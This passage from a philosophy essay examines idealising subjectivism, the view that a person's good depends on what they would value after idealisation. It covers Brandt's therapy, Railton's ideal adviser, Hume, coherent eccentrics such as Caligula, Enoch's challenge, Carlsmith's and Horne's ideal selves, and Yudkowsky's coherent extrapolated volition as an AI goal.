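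- Nobody may influence the person through prestige, loaded language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced moods.

Brandt relied on the psychology of learning. People acquire many desires by association, so he expected new associations to weaken badly formed ones. For example, a man who was poor as a child may crave far more money than he can use, and the craving may fade if he dwells on how little his last pay rise added to his life. Brandt expected the same of desires that depend on false beliefs, that people copied from their culture, or that generalise from an atypical case, such as a fear of all dogs after one bite. This resembles screening by origin, except that nobody has to decide in advance which origins are bad. But Brandt accepted that some desires from early childhood might resist any amount of therapy and would then count as rational, however they began.

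Peter Railton gave the ideal adviser its best-known form in two papers of 1986. His adviser is the person himself, but with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, who makes no errors of reasoning and never chooses ineffective means to his ends. A person's good is what this adviser would want him to want. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids.

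Brandt's patient has only the knowledge of his time, while Railton's adviser also knows relevant facts that nobody has discovered yet. Such an adviser would help answer a question that screening by origin left open, whether the woman who left school at eleven missed anything worthwhile. Her adviser would know what studying is like for someone with her mind and interests.

### Which mistakes are factual

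The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several people whose present desires seem mistaken. Only one of them, Alfred, is simply wrong about a fact. He wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If he knew this, he would no longer care whether it enjoyed its walks.

Betty campaigns passionately for a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice, and she would give it up if she realised that this was why. She too would be learning a fact, but it would change her mind only because she dislikes choosing causes that way. Someone else might learn the same thing about themselves and be delighted to share a cause with a friend.

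Cindy wants to raise people's average well-being, but would switch to total well-being if she saw what her current view implies. For instance, her current view can favour creating people who live in torment, as long as everyone else's torment is even worse. She could learn this from an argument, but she would change her view because the result repels her.

Giovanni thinks it's wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. He also thinks the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last and keep buying suits. Another person who knew the same facts would start donating.

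Ernesto will die under a boulder unless he cuts off his own hand. He knows this but can't bring himself to do it. He lacks a calm moment to step back, so time would help him more than information.

Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't want this. She is not mistaken about what her colleague would feel. Her two desires conflict, and she could not work out which to keep by learning more about her colleague's misery.

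David Hume gave a general reason for the difference between Alfred and Harriet. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, either that something exists when it doesn't or that some means will achieve an end when it won't. Alfred believes in a puppy that doesn't exist, and Lonnie wrongly believes that milk will settle his stomach. If a desire doesn't rest on any belief, it can't conflict with the facts, so learning more facts gives nobody a reason to abandon it.

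Information can even make such a desire more dangerous. In the earlier choice between two hours of pain for certain and a coin toss between no pain and six hours, the person who hates suffering chose the two hours, and the person who loves it chose the coin toss, which averages three. Suppose that each can now find out how the coin will land before choosing. The person who hates suffering picks the coin toss when it will bring no pain and the two hours otherwise, which cuts the average from two hours to one. The person who loves suffering does the opposite and raises the average from three hours to four. Each gains one hour by their own standard, but if the pain belongs to a third person, that person is worse off when the lover of suffering is informed.

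### Experiences that change basic desires

Denny, another of Carlsmith's characters, seems to be a counterexample to Hume. He knows that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to spend the money on a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives meant, or saw the results, he would want to donate, without having acquired any new belief about what the money can do.

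Hume's defenders can answer that Denny already cares about other people's lives, and that imagining those lives makes him attend to a desire he already had. Sobel gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tried it. Hume's defenders can similarly say that she already wants pleasant tastes and would learn that pineapple has one.

Some cases are harder to explain in this way. A man who has never wanted children may become a father and find that he would give his life for his daughter. His love for her need not fulfil any wish he had before. Experience seems to have given him a new basic desire. Brandt's therapy depends on this being possible, because conditioning works by causing desires to change, not by supplying reasons.

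But Hume can accept that experience changes basic desires, since a blow to the head can change them too. He denies that the facts show the earlier desire was a mistake. The father will probably say he had been missing something important. But a soldier who has seen a lot of killing may come to enjoy it, and he too has had an experience he previously lacked. We can count the father's change as a correction and the soldier's as a corruption only if we judge that loving a child is better than enjoying a killing.

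Vivid thinking has the same limitation. Allan Gibbard objected to Brandt that someone who dwelt on the details of digestion might stop enjoying meals with friends, but this would not show that the enjoyment was irrational. David Velleman added that people can represent the same facts vividly in different ways. If Denny pictures a mother whose child has recovered from malaria and also spends an evening at the piano in the showroom, the result may depend on which makes the stronger impression. Brandt cannot tell him how strong each impression ought to be without saying how much each option matters.

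### Whether one mind could compare every life

To advise someone on how to live, an ideal adviser would apparently have to know what many different lives are like from the inside. In a 1994 paper, Sobel doubted that anyone could. Suppose the adviser lives the lives one after another. Her memories of the first will affect how the second feels. Someone who remembers years in a big city can't find out what it is like to be an Amish woman who has never known any other life, because that unfamiliarity is part of the experience. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, she can't compare them until her memories return, and Sobel saw no reason to trust the judgment of someone who had suddenly remembered thousands of lives.

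Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. How a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. A timid man and a bold man would experience the same Arctic expedition very differently, and nobody can be both at once. An adviser with one character would therefore misjudge some lives. If she acquired a character that let her appreciate them all, she might be so unlike the person she advises that it would be unclear why her wishes should determine what is good for them.

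Defenders can reply that most decisions require far less. Lonnie-Plus only has to know about milk, water and Lonnie's stomach. For bigger decisions, an adviser could compare lives two at a time, so she never has to hold them all in mind. But 1,000 possible lives would require 499,500 comparisons, and her preferences might form a cycle like Ruth's.

By 2009 Sobel was defending idealisation, arguing that a desire deserves more authority when it responds to an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. He compared the procedure to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each and tries them in different orders. This convincingly explains why information helps, and it doesn't require the taster to know everything. But living a life changes a person more than tasting ice cream does,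 and she couldn't try a second childhood unaffected by the first. The objections therefore count more against the claim that a fully informed adviser's wishes *determine* a person's good than against the ordinary advice to learn more before choosing.

### Path dependence

Tasters vary the order of flavours because it can affect their verdict. The order in which people encounter books, arguments and experiences may likewise affect their values. Two people could start with the same values and eventually learn the same things, but end up with different values because they learned them in a different order.

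A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose Clara's values lie on a scale from −10 (complete withdrawal from the world) to 10 (complete devotion to politics). She starts at 0 and has two memoirs to read, a hermit's at −8 and a campaigner's at 8. Each book moves her halfway towards its position, unless that position is more than 10 points from hers, in which case she finds the book absurd and doesn't move.

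If Clara reads the hermit first, she moves to −4. The campaigner is now 12 points away and doesn't influence her. She then rereads both books many times, as Brandt might recommend, and the hermit moves her to −6, then −7, and closer and closer to −8. Had she read the campaigner first, she would have ended up close to 8. Either way, she would have had the same information and would probably have felt that she had given the book she rejected a fair hearing.

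If Clara never dismisses a book, path dependence takes a different form. Her first book hardly matters in the long run, but if she keeps alternating between the two, her values end up swinging between about −2.7 and 2.7, depending on which she read last. More time to reflect would not settle them either.

Real people may be more stable than Clara. Perhaps most would reach similar values whichever sensible order they followed, though nobody has been able to test this. Another reply, suggested by Carlsmith, is to look for what the end points have in common. He thinks hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if his idealised selves disagreed about much else.

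This is a sensible reply about cats and bricks, but it doesn't help Clara choose between a hermitage and politics. She could average her two end points, but that gives 0, where she started, and neither of her better-read selves would want her to live that way. Even if the end points agreed, that would not prove much, since every route starts from the same childhood and may preserve any bias that childhood gave her.

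### Caligula, the anorexic and the Tuesday man

Philosophers have imagined "ideally coherent eccentrics", people who would keep appalling or bizarre values whatever they read and in whatever order. The best known is Gibbard's Caligula, who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. In Hopster's (2017) *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Caligula is perfectly coherent, imaginative and well informed. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and his judgment survives full scrutiny in light of his other values.

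Gibbard also imagined a coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have the figure that eating enough to live would give her. She sees herself accurately, knows she will die and has no competing wish strong enough to change her mind. Many real patients, by contrast, misjudge their size or feel torn about eating.

Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and that it will happen to him, but he doesn't care about it in advance.

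Realists use these characters against idealising subjectivism. With Caligula, the argument runs:

1. If idealising subjectivism is true, people have reason to do whatever their own values would support after idealisation.
2. After idealisation, Caligula's values would still support torture.
3. So if idealising subjectivism is true, Caligula has reason to torture people.
4. Caligula has no such reason.
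5. So idealising subjectivism is false.

A subjectivist can't answer this case by requiring more coherence or information, because Caligula already has as much of both as anyone could require. The case also supports the garbage in, garbage out objection, because anyone who thinks Caligula's values are bad must accept that no procedure described so far would improve them.

### Street's reply

Sharon Street accepts the third step and denies the fourth. In a 2009 paper, she argues that such characters seem mistaken only because people haven't imagined them in enough detail. Hopster quotes her as saying that one of them, properly imagined, would resemble "an interesting visitor from another planet" more than a human being. Such a visitor could have very different values from ours without having missed anything.

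Hopster develops this reply. The historical Caligula had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests that he was reflective or well informed, so he may well have been mistaken by his own standards. A creature that knew everything relevant, had considered every other way to amuse itself and still preferred torture would probably not share our evolutionary history. Hopster doubts that our intuitions about a creature so unlike us are worth much. Street's view also still lets other people stop Caligula, and she suggests separating the question of whether he is immoral from the question of what he has reason to do.

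Experiments give Hopster some support. Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people were less inclined to apply a single moral standard to individuals from very different cultures, and even less inclined to apply one to beings from outer space. But Hopster also cites a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, in which participants treated the morality of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in 60 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for early abortion. Torturing people for fun seems much closer to the bank robbery. Neither study covered coherent eccentrics, and we can't settle whether Caligula is mistaken by looking at how people ordinarily talk about morality.

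The Tuesday man shows how much the details of a case can matter. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises two ways Street considers filling them in. In the first, the man starts to care about his pain as soon as Tuesday begins. His earlier self schemes to give the Tuesday self an agonising operation, and the Tuesday self tries to cancel it, almost as if they were two people at war. In the second, he remains indifferent on Tuesdays too. Street calls this version Indy and imagines that some odd evolutionary history gave him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he regards his pain with calm detachment, as a Buddhist monk might regard the pain of hot coals, so it no longer seems foolish of him to book the operation for a Tuesday.

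Chappell objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described, who discounts Tuesday's pain simply because it falls on a Tuesday. Indy has an ordinary reason to prefer Tuesdays, since pain doesn't make him suffer then. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain.

To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine causes the suffering, and on Tuesday it also removes any detachment, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

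This is a good objection to Indy, because Street made him seem reasonable by giving him a normal concern to avoid suffering. But Chappell doesn't identify any error in the genuine Tuesday man, who has no false beliefs and doesn't contradict himself. Chappell relies on the intuition that such indifference is irrational. Most people share that intuition, but Street can still say that they are judging an alien by human standards.

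She also uses the eccentrics to argue against realism. If there is an independent truth about value, realists have to explain why they have found it and Caligula, or a man devoted to counting blades of grass, has not. If they can't do this without assuming their own values, she says, they are like people who insist that they have won the lottery without looking at the numbers. Realists can answer that some sets of values, unlike lottery tickets, are more likely than others to be correct. But when they say that kindness is more likely to be correct than cruelty, they are relying on the values in dispute, much as they did in their replies to her argument about evolution.

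A realist might wonder whether both sides could be right. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, observes that on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view, almost any way of sorting actions corresponds to some property. If so, Caligula's word "good" could stand for a different property from ours, and his claim that torture is good could be true. But Clarke-Doane also points out that conclusions about what is good, unlike scientific ones, are supposed to lead to action. Someone who learned that torture is bad in our sense and good in Caligula's would still have to decide whether to torture.

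Hopster also discusses a human example of repugnant values, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism and thinks he was wrong about what he had reason to do. On Street's view, he was wrong only if his values at the time, together with the facts, already gave him a reason to reject racism. Hopster thinks they may well have. If they gave him no such reason, Hopster finds it odd that he should now blame his former self for failing to see one.

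Many racists hold false beliefs about the people they despise, and some would change if they lost those beliefs. But when the former Klansman condemns his younger self, he may mean that he knew what he was doing to people and didn't care, and that not caring was the worst thing about him. Street can agree that his earlier values were wrong by the standard of his present ones, but she can say they were mistaken only if something else he valued at the time counted against them.

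## Choosing between idealisation procedures

There are many ways to idealise people's values, but Street's argument about Caligula refers to what people would value after idealisation as if there were only one. Brandt's therapy uses the science of the day, while Railton's adviser uses every relevant fact, so a desire could survive one procedure but not the other.

The choice of procedure can determine whether Harriet, who wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, keeps her malice. Suppose her malice has strength 7 and her wish to be rid of it has strength 4. If the procedure resolves conflicts in favour of the stronger desire, she keeps her malice and stops minding it. If it gives priority to people's wishes about their own desires, she loses the malice. Most people would recommend the second procedure, but Sobel cites the philosopher Michael Smith's argument that anyone who bases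 reasons on desires alone has no grounds for favouring desires about desires over whichever desire is stronger.

If Harriet prefers the second procedure because her parents taught her to admire self-control, her upbringing has influenced both her values and the method she uses to correct them. The "garbage in, garbage out" objection therefore applies to the choice of procedure as well as to the values that go into it.

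### Enoch's challenge

Before asking which procedure to use, a subjectivist has to explain why anyone should idealise at all. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares idealising a person with improving a watch. Changing a watch's battery or having it cleaned can make it a better guide to the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, whatever it showed would be correct, and you would have no such reason to repair it.

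A village might have a law that its market opens when the church clock strikes nine. If the clock ran slow, the market would still open on time, because the clock alone sets the legal opening time. The villagers might want to repair the clock so they can catch their trains, but then they would care about railway time, which doesn't depend on their clock.

Realists can idealise for the same reason that people repair watches, which is to get more accurate results. They think that calm, information and careful thought help people find out what is valuable. They still have to show that a given procedure has this effect, and they have no independent standard for checking it, like the radio time signal used to check a watch. Idealising subjectivists must instead explain why what is valuable for a person depends on the desires the person would have if better informed.

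Enoch thinks this puts subjectivists in a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they get absurd results. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, so his actual desire would give him a reason to drink petrol. If subjectivists rely on idealised desires, they get better results, but idealising is justified only if there is an independent truth to find.

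Enoch considers several other reasons a subjectivist might give for idealising. One is that idealisation gives the right answers, but so would any theory designed to give them. Another comes from David Lewis, who noticed that people unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it fully, and trust their desires more afterwards. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps to reveal them.

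He exempts subjectivists who openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. This exemption is large because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all presented their theories in roughly that way.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel answers that idealisation does track independent facts, but these are facts about what an option would be like, not about its value. He gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. If desires determine what is good for her, it makes sense to use her desires for the options as they really are.

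He also denies rigging the conditions to get the answers he wants. Researchers could run his ice cream test double-blind, without anyone knowing or caring which flavour ought to win. It is also very hard to predict what a fully informed person would recommend, so full information would be a strange choice for anyone who wanted to rig the result.

He also rejects the view that subjectivists should start from actual desires by default. Subjectivism is appealing partly because a person's good should not seem alien to them. But people don't usually feel alienated from something just because they didn't know they would like it. For example, visitors happily ask locals which restaurants are good, even though the answers will change what they want.

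Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains. But the reply explains why a subjectivist would want people to have accurate information. That explanation works for the cases of the woman and her sweetheart and of Alfred, who wants to make a robot puppy happy.

Sobel's defence doesn't justify many of the other changes that idealisation is supposed to make. Betty may fully understand the cause she campaigns for and be ignorant only of her own motives. Harriet and Caligula already have an accurate idea of the suffering they want, and Ruth may know her three cities intimately and still prefer them in a circle. These cases don't refute Sobel, because he defends only the use of information and experience, but the other procedures need a different defence.

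Even accurate experience of the options can leave open which one a person prefers. The ice cream taster should be equally hungry for each flavour, but her preference may depend on how hungry she is. She might prefer caramel after a long walk and lemon after a large dinner, without misjudging either flavour. It would be sensible to test her when she is as hungry as she will be when she eats the ice cream. This rule is harder to apply to careers, because a job can change the character of the person who does it. She might prefer banking if she became a banker, but teaching if she became a teacher.

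The philosopher Donald Hubin's more cautious theory uses facts only to find the means to what a person already wants for its own sake. Enoch asks why only these desires should count. Sobel thinks this question shows how much Enoch demands, because a theory that gave authority to every actual desire would include desires the person disowns, and the person's good could then seem alien to them.

### Carlsmith's three options

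Joe Carlsmith was sympathetic to idealising subjectivism but came to doubt that it could determine which procedure to use. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose Vera, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that she would become an egoist if she read it. Would her idealised self have read it? The novel might be a kind of brainwashing, or it might show her a way of life she would rightly find more attractive.

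Under one possible test, a method of persuasion fails if it would have worked whatever its message. A hypnotist who can make people believe anything fails. The novel may pass, because it may persuade people only through what it says, so the test doesn't settle Vera's case. Some attachments that seem healthy also fail. People tend to love whichever town they grew up in, and hardly anyone would call that brainwashing.

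Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for someone like Vera.

**Without reference to her attitudes.** He thinks the most promising standard of this kind is full information. If there is no independent truth about value, a person who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn, so they have no reason to put off a decision. By this standard, Vera's idealised self has read the novel and every other book.

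But Vera's final values may depend on the order in which she reads the books, and full information doesn't specify an order or a way to resolve conflicts between her values. If Hume was right that she can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she knows now, she can't work it out by adding the remaining facts either. Someone would have to add rules, for example about how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with firm judgments. People could borrow such rules from science, where they can check the answers, but they would need a reason to think the same rules work for values.

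The usual advice to reflect in calm conditions is also a substantive choice. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that if people reflected somewhere where nobody was poor or ill and nothing was urgent, they might not develop the desperation that leads some to devote their lives to helping others. They might become more interested in planning a future utopia. Reflecting in a refugee camp could well have the opposite effect.

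Full information might also produce a very strange adviser. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complex patterns. The present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. The being insists that this would be a terrible mistake, but it can't explain to him why the machines are appealing. It is hard to say whether he should believe it, since few people would decide what is good for an ant by asking what the ant would want if it knew everything.

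**By her actual attitudes.** Vera could instead use whichever procedure she now endorses. If she distrusts the novel, her idealised self would not read it. CEV relies partly on a similar idea, because it takes account of how people want to be extrapolated.

Most people have no settled view about which idealisation procedure to use. Vera may distrust this novel and also think that an open-minded person should read anything. Which view she favours may depend on the weather or the last book she read. It is also unclear why her opinions about procedures should take priority over her other values, just as it was unclear why Harriet's wish about her malice should take priority over the malice.

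This option also makes her present opinions about procedures infallible, since they determine which of her other values are mistaken and can't be corrected themselves. Suppose Vera endorses a method that strongly favours simple principles, and then learns that it would remove her special concern for her own children. Most people would count this against the method, but she can't. The schoolmaster could do even worse, since he might prefer to improve his values by consulting other experienced men.

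It would be circular for Vera to use the procedure that she would choose if she were idealised, because nobody can tell what she would choose without first deciding how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about the best voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

We can avoid the circle by requiring only that people approve of the procedure after they go through it. But both reading the novel and avoiding it meet this requirement, since Vera would become an egoist who is glad she read it or remain an altruist who is glad she didn't. Brainwashing can meet it too, because someone skilled enough to change a victim's values can probably also make the victim grateful for the change. The requirement excludes some procedures, such as reading a novel that turns people into miserable egoists who long to be altruists again. But a procedure can meet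 it without any connection to what the person cared about at the start.

Carlsmith also considers adding checks. Suppose ten copies of him think for a thousand years, and another ten have to approve each step of their reasoning. He would still wonder why not use a hundred copies or a billion years, and who checks the second group. In practice, people stop when more checking would take too much time or effort. That is a good reason to act on a result, but it doesn't explain why the result should *make* anything valuable.

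### Small steps

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, suggests idealising in small steps, with each version of a person approving the step to the next. For example, people busy preventing a catastrophe might trust a version of themselves who no longer faces the danger. That version would then choose the next improvement, probably better than they could.

This procedure requires approval before each change, so brainwashers can't justify what they did by pointing to their victims' gratitude. Vera would not approve of reading the novel if she knew it would turn her into an egoist.

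She might still become an egoist gradually. Suppose her concern for strangers is 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and at every stage she approves any step that lowers it by at most 2 points and gives her something in return, such as a simpler set of principles. After 40 two-point steps, her concern is down to 10. She approved each step when she took it, but the original Vera would have been horrified by the result.

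She could prevent this by giving her original self a veto over every later stage. If that self would accept a total loss of at most 10 points, her concern could never fall below 80. But if the schoolmaster's original self had the same veto and used it against any later self who thought wives may own property, he would go on believing that they may not, however long he reflected.

Christiano thinks that even small, simple steps can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others, much as early decisions in a group can shift the balance of power. He expects the method to help most with obvious and urgent problems, after which people still have to decide which kinds of idealisation are best. So although small steps make a sudden disaster less likely, they don't remove the arbitrariness of the starting values or the path.

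### Hoping for agreement between procedures

Vera wouldn't need to choose between idealisation procedures if every sensible one led her to the same values. Her idealised values would then not depend on an arbitrary choice of procedure, but all the procedures could still preserve a bias in her starting values.

Nobody knows whether all sensible idealisation procedures would give the same result, and it depends on which ones count as sensible. Brainwashing presumably doesn't, since it can produce almost any values. But whether to include reading the novel is the question Vera began with. If she leaves it out, the remaining procedures may all support her staying an altruist, and that agreement will be partly a result of leaving it out.

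Some people argue that Vera should bet on agreement anyway. If the procedures agree, she will gain by following them, and if they don't, no result is better than any other, so she has nothing to lose. Another of Carlsmith's readers objected that only people whose values are still unsettled have nothing to lose. Vera already cares about strangers, so by her present values she would lose a great deal by becoming an egoist.

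Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the procedures agree, in which case following one of them would gain her 10 units of whatever she cares about. If they disagree, she expects to lose 5 by following one. On average she would lose 0.5 units:

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5

If her values were less settled and she expected to lose only 1 unit when the procedures disagree, she would gain 2.3 on average:

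0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3

The more confident she is in her values, the less reason she has to defer to an idealisation procedure. Unfortunately, the same reasoning gives the schoolmaster little reason to defer, because he is very confident in his values too.

### Choosing an ideal self

The philosopher Horne expects many equally ideal selves and asks what a subjectivist should do about them. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and intellectual stimulation, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information and coherent values, she might become a conservationist, a climate scientist or an investment banker who funds green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds meaning and friendship in blowing up power stations. Information rules out some of her options, but it also adds others she would never have thought of.

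She could follow the ideal self closest to her present self. Horne objects that people could measure closeness by the number of shared values, their strength or how long she has held them, and that several ideal selves might tie. Giving her present values this special status is also odd, since the point of idealising was to improve them.

Alternatively, the ideal selves could vote. Suppose three of them rank the careers as follows:

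| Ideal self | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservationist | conservation | science | banking |
| Scientist | science | banking | conservation |
| Banker | banking | conservation | science |

Two of the three prefer conservation to science, two prefer science to banking, and two prefer banking to conservation. The majority preferences are therefore circular, like Ruth's preferences about cities. Giving two points for each first choice and one for each second choice doesn't settle the choice, because every career gets three points.

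Horne suspects that some voting rule could solve such technical problems. The more serious objection is that Greenie could hardly ever work out the result, and might have no motivation to act on it if she did, whereas subjectivists want people's reasons to be able to motivate them. The result would also depend on who had a vote, since adding ten slightly different eco-terrorists could change it.

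Horne therefore proposes that Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose to obey if she could survey them all. This ideal self would act like a trustee, using its own judgment about how to look after her interests.

Horne argues that the actual Greenie can make this choice, even though Greenie's ignorance and confusion were the reasons for idealising. Idealisation has already made every candidate fully informed and coherent, so Greenie can't choose a trustee who would mistake petrol for gin.

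This is a reasonable way to break a tie between good options, but nothing guarantees that the options are good. Horne accepts that Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this is who she always wanted to be. The proposal also requires her to have a definite preference among the candidates, and she might choose differently in a different mood. A definite preference would settle the choice, but it would depend on tastes that may be as arbitrary as any of her other values. Horne also assumes that an ideal self is informed and coherent, so subjectivists still have to explain why those qualities matter.

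Carlsmith gives the actual self even more freedom. When a friend worried that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. Carlsmith treats his own idealised selves as advisers, and he expects to trust them less as they become harder to understand. He thinks little remains of idealising subjectivism except the claims that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value and that they can decide how far to trust different procedures and hypothetical selves.

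He therefore accepts that people must partly create their values by choosing them, but admits that he hasn't fully explained how such a choice differs from an arbitrary pick. Someone choosing between two identical bales of hay doesn't care which they get, whereas someone choosing between the puppies and the mirrored machines may fear making a terrible mistake. But if no standard governs the choice, it is hard to see what the mistake could be. They might regret the choice later, but that regret would only be the opinion of another possible self.

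This is good advice for Vera. She can refuse to read the novel because she cares about strangers, without first proving that it brainwashes people. But the schoolmaster has the same freedom. If he met an idealised version of himself who thought that wives may own property, he could reject that version, and Carlsmith could call this a mistake only if it frustrated something else the schoolmaster valued.

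## Combining the extrapolated values of many people

Carlsmith would let the schoolmaster reject an idealised self who thinks wives should be allowed to own property. The schoolmaster would have less power to reject that view if his neighbours' idealised wishes counted alongside his own. Those neighbours would include the widow next door, whose judgment Rawls's conditions might have excluded.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an initial goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The goal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), combines the extrapolated volitions of everyone alive. To extrapolate someone's volition is to predict what they would want under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition"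 is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

### The definition

Yudkowsky's definition of humanity's CEV has eight clauses:

- Knew more: people have the relevant facts, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
- Thought faster: people have thought for longer, or more cleverly. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week, and prefer it.
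- Were more the people we wished we were: Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
- Had grown up farther together: the AI predicts how people would influence one another, since nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.
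- Converges rather than diverges: if people's later values depend on decisions they haven't made yet, the AI keeps their options open.
- Cohere rather than interfere: the AI acts on wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose.
- Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated: people can exclude desires that they don't want the AI to count.
- Interpreted as we wish that interpreted: the AI can rewrite the whole procedure, or replace it, if that is what people would want.

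The last two clauses look circular, like using the procedure you would choose if you were idealised. Yudkowsky avoids the circularity by having programmers write a fixed first version, which then works out what version people would prefer. He admits that different first versions might lead to different final ones, but this doesn't trouble him much as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

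### Acting only where wishes agree

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction about what someone would want. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would first need a long education, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

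The AI acts when many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle. It considers how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a firm, clear objection from 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Stopping something requires less agreement than making it happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Under this rule, Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self could veto a project much more easily than it could impose its mirrored machines. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would have to stop rather than guess.

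He held these rules tentatively. Within two days of first writing them down, he had decided that they might belong to the society people would choose to live in rather than to the AI's starting instructions.

### The ancient Greeks

Giving the AI the values that people hold today would be simpler, but it could impose those values on every later generation. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later article on the reference website Arbital, illustrates this with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligent AI and programmed it with their own values, they would have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle, and everyone since would have been stuck with that goal. The 2004 text makes the same point with Americans in 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

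Letting values drift isn't a solution either, because they could get worse. For example, people might alter their own brains and accidentally leave themselves in a permanent, blissful stupor. The Greeks would have needed a description of improvement general enough to cover beliefs they didn't know were wrong. Yudkowsky suggests describing it as learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. In 2004 he also asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and feared making a mistake. Neither side would follow the other's values, but each could want the other to extrapolate everybody's wishes.

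The example is a persuasive argument against fixing today's values for ever. It gives less support to the claim that CEV would have saved the Greeks from theirs, because that depends on why they admired death in battle. If they had false beliefs about war or had never heard the case against it, extrapolation could have changed their minds. But a well-informed warrior might still have wanted a glorious death. Europeans moved away from Greek values partly through argument, but also through conquest, conversion and accident, whereas CEV is supposed to follow only the changes that fit its own description of an improvement.

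In the later account's shorter definition, the AI does what people now living would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as quickly as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control. It does this only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. Yudkowsky came to think CEV was too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very powerful AI. He thought developers should start with an AI that performs limited tasks, use it to escape the immediate danger, and consider CEV for their second AI.

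### Errors that everyone shares

Combining many people's wishes removes some bad values that would survive if each person idealised alone. Caligula's values are coherent, but almost everyone else would strongly oppose his wish to torture for fun, so the AI would not act on it. But a bias that people share through evolution or culture would remain, as it did when the official averaged her answers about parental leave. Agreement could make such a bias more dangerous, because the AI acts most readily on the wishes that everyone shares.

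It also matters whether the extrapolation includes the victims of a bias. People despised by another nation would be included, so they could object. But if all of humanity underrates the suffering of some creature that the AI doesn't extrapolate, only the humans who care about that creature will object on its behalf. The shared errors most likely to survive are therefore about beings whose values aren't extrapolated, such as the possible bias against digital minds that Dale and Saad mention.

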